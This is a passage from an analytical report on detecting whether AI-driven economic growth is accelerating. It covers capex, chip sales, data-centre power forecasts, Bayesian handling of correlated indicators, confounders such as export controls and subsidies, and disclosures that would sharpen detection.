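| Real yield on 30-year US government bonds | US Treasury, daily, one day | 2.7% (level) | 0.5 points | Above 3.7% | Below 1.7% |

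The site record needs a two-year comparison because its estimates are so uncertain. Over one year, it would have to grow almost fivefold to count as growing faster. The Texas data cover just three months, and the state's pause on new connections makes the trend hard to interpret.

With these thresholds, each series has about a 2% chance of a false "faster" reading in any year. Among ten independent series, the chance of at least one false reading is about 21%. Waiting until three series agree is enough of a safeguard only if they really are independent.

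### When several series repeat the same evidence

Suppose an analyst thinks there is a 5% chance that AI-driven growth is beginning to accelerate. If it is, there is a 60% chance that the large technology companies sharply raise their capex. If it isn't, there is still a 10% chance that they do so out of excessive optimism.

Chip sales, data-centre construction and orders for electrical equipment all respond to capex. If capex jumps, each has a 95% chance of a "faster" reading, whatever the reason for the jump. If it doesn't, measurement error still gives each a 5% chance. The probability of a "faster" reading for chip sales is then:

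With AI-driven acceleration: 0.60 × 0.95 + 0.40 × 0.05 = 0.59

Without it: 0.10 × 0.95 + 0.90 × 0.05 = 0.14

The reading is 4.2 times as likely if growth is accelerating as if it is not, which raises the analyst's probability of an acceleration from 5% to 18%. If all three series look fast and the analyst treats them as independent, multiplying the odds by 4.2 three times gives a probability of 80%. But the three series mostly confirm that capex jumped, and a jump in capex is only six times as likely with an acceleration as without one.

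| Evidence | Probability of AI-driven acceleration |
|---|---|
| None | 5% |
| One "faster" reading | 18% |
| Three, wrongly treated as independent | 80% |
| Three, allowing for their shared cause | 24% |
| Three, plus one independent reading four times as likely with an acceleration | 56% |

One independent indicator is therefore far more useful than two extra series driven by capex. Productivity growth at companies that buy AI services but don't build data centres would be a good candidate.

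The real series may be growing more dependent on one another. Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle held 71% of the world's AI computing at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. A decision by one of them can change several rows of the table at once.

### Forecasts as a baseline for surprise

A reading can be far from the trend without surprising anyone. For example, capex growth below 50% would count as slower in the table, but analysts already expect 37–44% in 2027. An analyst should therefore change their mind only when a reading differs from both the trend and what good forecasters expected.

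Short-range spending forecasts have done well. Epoch AI projected in June 2026 that capex would overtake operating cash flow in the third quarter, and this happened for the four largest spenders combined. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) also reports that the large cloud companies' capex had quadrupled since GPT-4's release in March 2023, in line with an earlier projection. But the opening dates Epoch AI projected for individual data centres were months too early.

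Forecasts of AI's power needs differ widely. *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025*, from the United Nations telecommunications agency ITU, projected that AI data centres would need about 21 GW in 2025. It cited research from RAND, an American think tank, that put the need at 68 GW by 2027 and up to 327 GW by 2030.

The forecast of 21 GW for 2025 was fairly accurate. Assuming installation takes three months, about 25 GW of AI capacity was running at the end of that year. Growth at a constant rate from 21 GW in 2025 to 68 GW in 2027 would give about 38 GW in 2026. The 96 sites in Epoch AI's database had 19.6 GW of facility power in late November. Epoch AI estimates that they hold 46% of the world's AI computing capacity. If their share of AI power is the same, the world total is about 43 GW. That is slightly above the forecast path, but uncertainty about the database's share alone gives a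 range of 25 to 65 GW.

By 2030 the choice of baseline matters much more. At 70% load, RAND's upper figure of 327 GW implies about 2,000 TWh a year, twice what the IEA expects all data centres to use. An outcome of 1,500 TWh would be far above the IEA's projection but well below RAND's upper figure.

Forecasts about what happens after a breakthrough are less useful for this purpose. *Five years after AGI, what will be humanity's energy consumption?* (2024), a question on the forecasting site Metaculus, had an estimate of 422,000 TWh, based on contributions from only 28 people. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) here means AI with broadly human-level abilities. The world uses roughly 185,000 TWh of primary energy a year, so if AGI arrived today, reaching the estimate within five years would take growth of about 18% a year. In the growth models discussed earlier, this would fit output growth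 of 30% if energy use per unit of output fell by about 10% a year. The question provides no baseline for next year's figures.

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, has graded the 2025 predictions in its scenario *AI 2027*. Measurable progress ran at about 65% of the predicted pace when the group averaged across categories, and at 75% when it weighted every prediction equally. Seven of the 15 predictions concerned computing, so computing probably came closer to the forecast than the other categories.

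Cotra's 2020 model of AI timelines similarly came close on spending and computing per dollar but greatly underestimated improvements in algorithms. Forecasts of hardware therefore seem a better baseline than forecasts of what the hardware will achieve.

### What could mislead an observer

Trade restrictions can make sales jump because buyers rush to order before a ban. Suppose a country that normally buys 10% of the world's AI chips buys a full year's supply in the last quarter before a ban. World sales would be 30% above trend that quarter, just enough to look like an acceleration, and would then fall to 10% below trend. The 10% share in this example is roughly China's. Epoch AI's *AI chips* reports that about 10% of the world's AI computing since 2022 has ended up in China, including chips that China makes itself. Waiting for a second high quarter would avoid this false alarm.

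Export controls also lead to smuggling. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100e reached China illegally through 2025. The median estimate of 660,000 is about a third of China's computing but only 3% of the world's.

Stockpiling can also happen without a ban, for instance if buyers fear a shortage. Chipmakers report their own inventories in their accounts, and Epoch AI uses changes in Nvidia's and AMD's inventories to estimate how many chips they have made but not yet sold. Customers' stockpiles are harder to see, and the best sign of them is a growing gap between chip sales and the power available at data centres.

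Subsidies can raise construction even if nobody expects AI to earn more. If a government pays a fifth of a data centre's cost, some projects that would have lost money become profitable. Capex and grid requests would rise while cloud sales per dollar invested fell.

Capex could drop because lenders demanded higher interest, even while customers wanted more computing than they could get. Rental prices and cloud sales would then stay high. If those fell too, weak demand would be the more likely explanation.

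A voluntary pause in AI training could cut electricity use within days while chip deliveries continued under existing contracts. The five leading developers used about 38% of the AI computing in operation at the end of 2025. If half of that was for research and training and the developers shut that half down, the world's use of AI computing would fall by about 19%. If they used those chips to serve customers instead, electricity use might hardly change and sales of AI services could rise. A pause would therefore be hard to detect from infrastructure data alone, though it could greatly slow the development of new models.

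AI-driven growth might also need little new hardware, and then most of the indicators in the table wouldn't show it. Epoch AI reports that OpenAI researchers' use of coding agents, valued at the prices outside customers pay, has recently been doubling roughly every month. A year at that rate would multiply use about 4,000-fold, so it can't last long. But it shows how fast AI use can grow inside one company while chip sales follow their old trend.

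Research papers offer some evidence that doesn't depend on capex. On a large preprint site, the share of new mathematics papers that acknowledged AI help rose from 4% in April 2026 to 25% in August, but authors may just have become more willing to admit using AI. The share that credited AI with a substantial research contribution is more informative to follow, and it was only 6% in August.

### Disclosures that would help

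Publishing chipmakers' unit sales would shorten the detection time most. Amazon's single disclosure showed that an outside estimate of its chips had been 1.8 times too high. If Nvidia, Broadcom, Amazon and AMD published quarterly shipments by model, new errors might fall from 10% a quarter to 3%. If the doubling time then fell from nine months to six, the change could show in the first quarter rather than the third, ignoring noise from new product generations.

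AI developers could publish how much power and how many chips they use. Epoch AI notes that OpenAI is the only leading developer to have directly disclosed its computing capacity over time in terms of power. OpenAI reported 0.2 GW at the end of 2023, 0.6 GW a year later and 1.9 GW at the end of 2025. Epoch converts these figures to about 103,000, 386,000 and 1.7 million H100e. These estimates imply that each gigawatt provided about 40% more computing at the end of 2025 than a year earlier, in line with the general improvement in AI hardware. But Epoch had to assume which chips OpenAI was using. If one developer published its chip counts alongside its power use, analysts could test the conversion.

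Utilities could publish the combined monthly electricity use of all their large data centres. This would distinguish running chips from stored ones without revealing any one customer's consumption. The EIA's proposed yearly survey would be more complete, but too slow to show a change within three quarters.

It would also help to know how AI companies divide their computing between research and paying customers, and how much of their research they delegate to AI. To keep these figures from competitors, companies could report them to a regulator or an independent auditor, who would publish only industry totals a quarter later. If research sped up on existing chips, even these delayed totals would give more warning than any series in the table.

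Forecasters could make surprises easier to measure by publishing a range for each series before every release. If about nine in ten results fell within their 90% ranges over several years, a result outside the range would be good evidence that something had changed. Most existing forecasts are for 2027 or 2030, so it will take years to learn which to trust.
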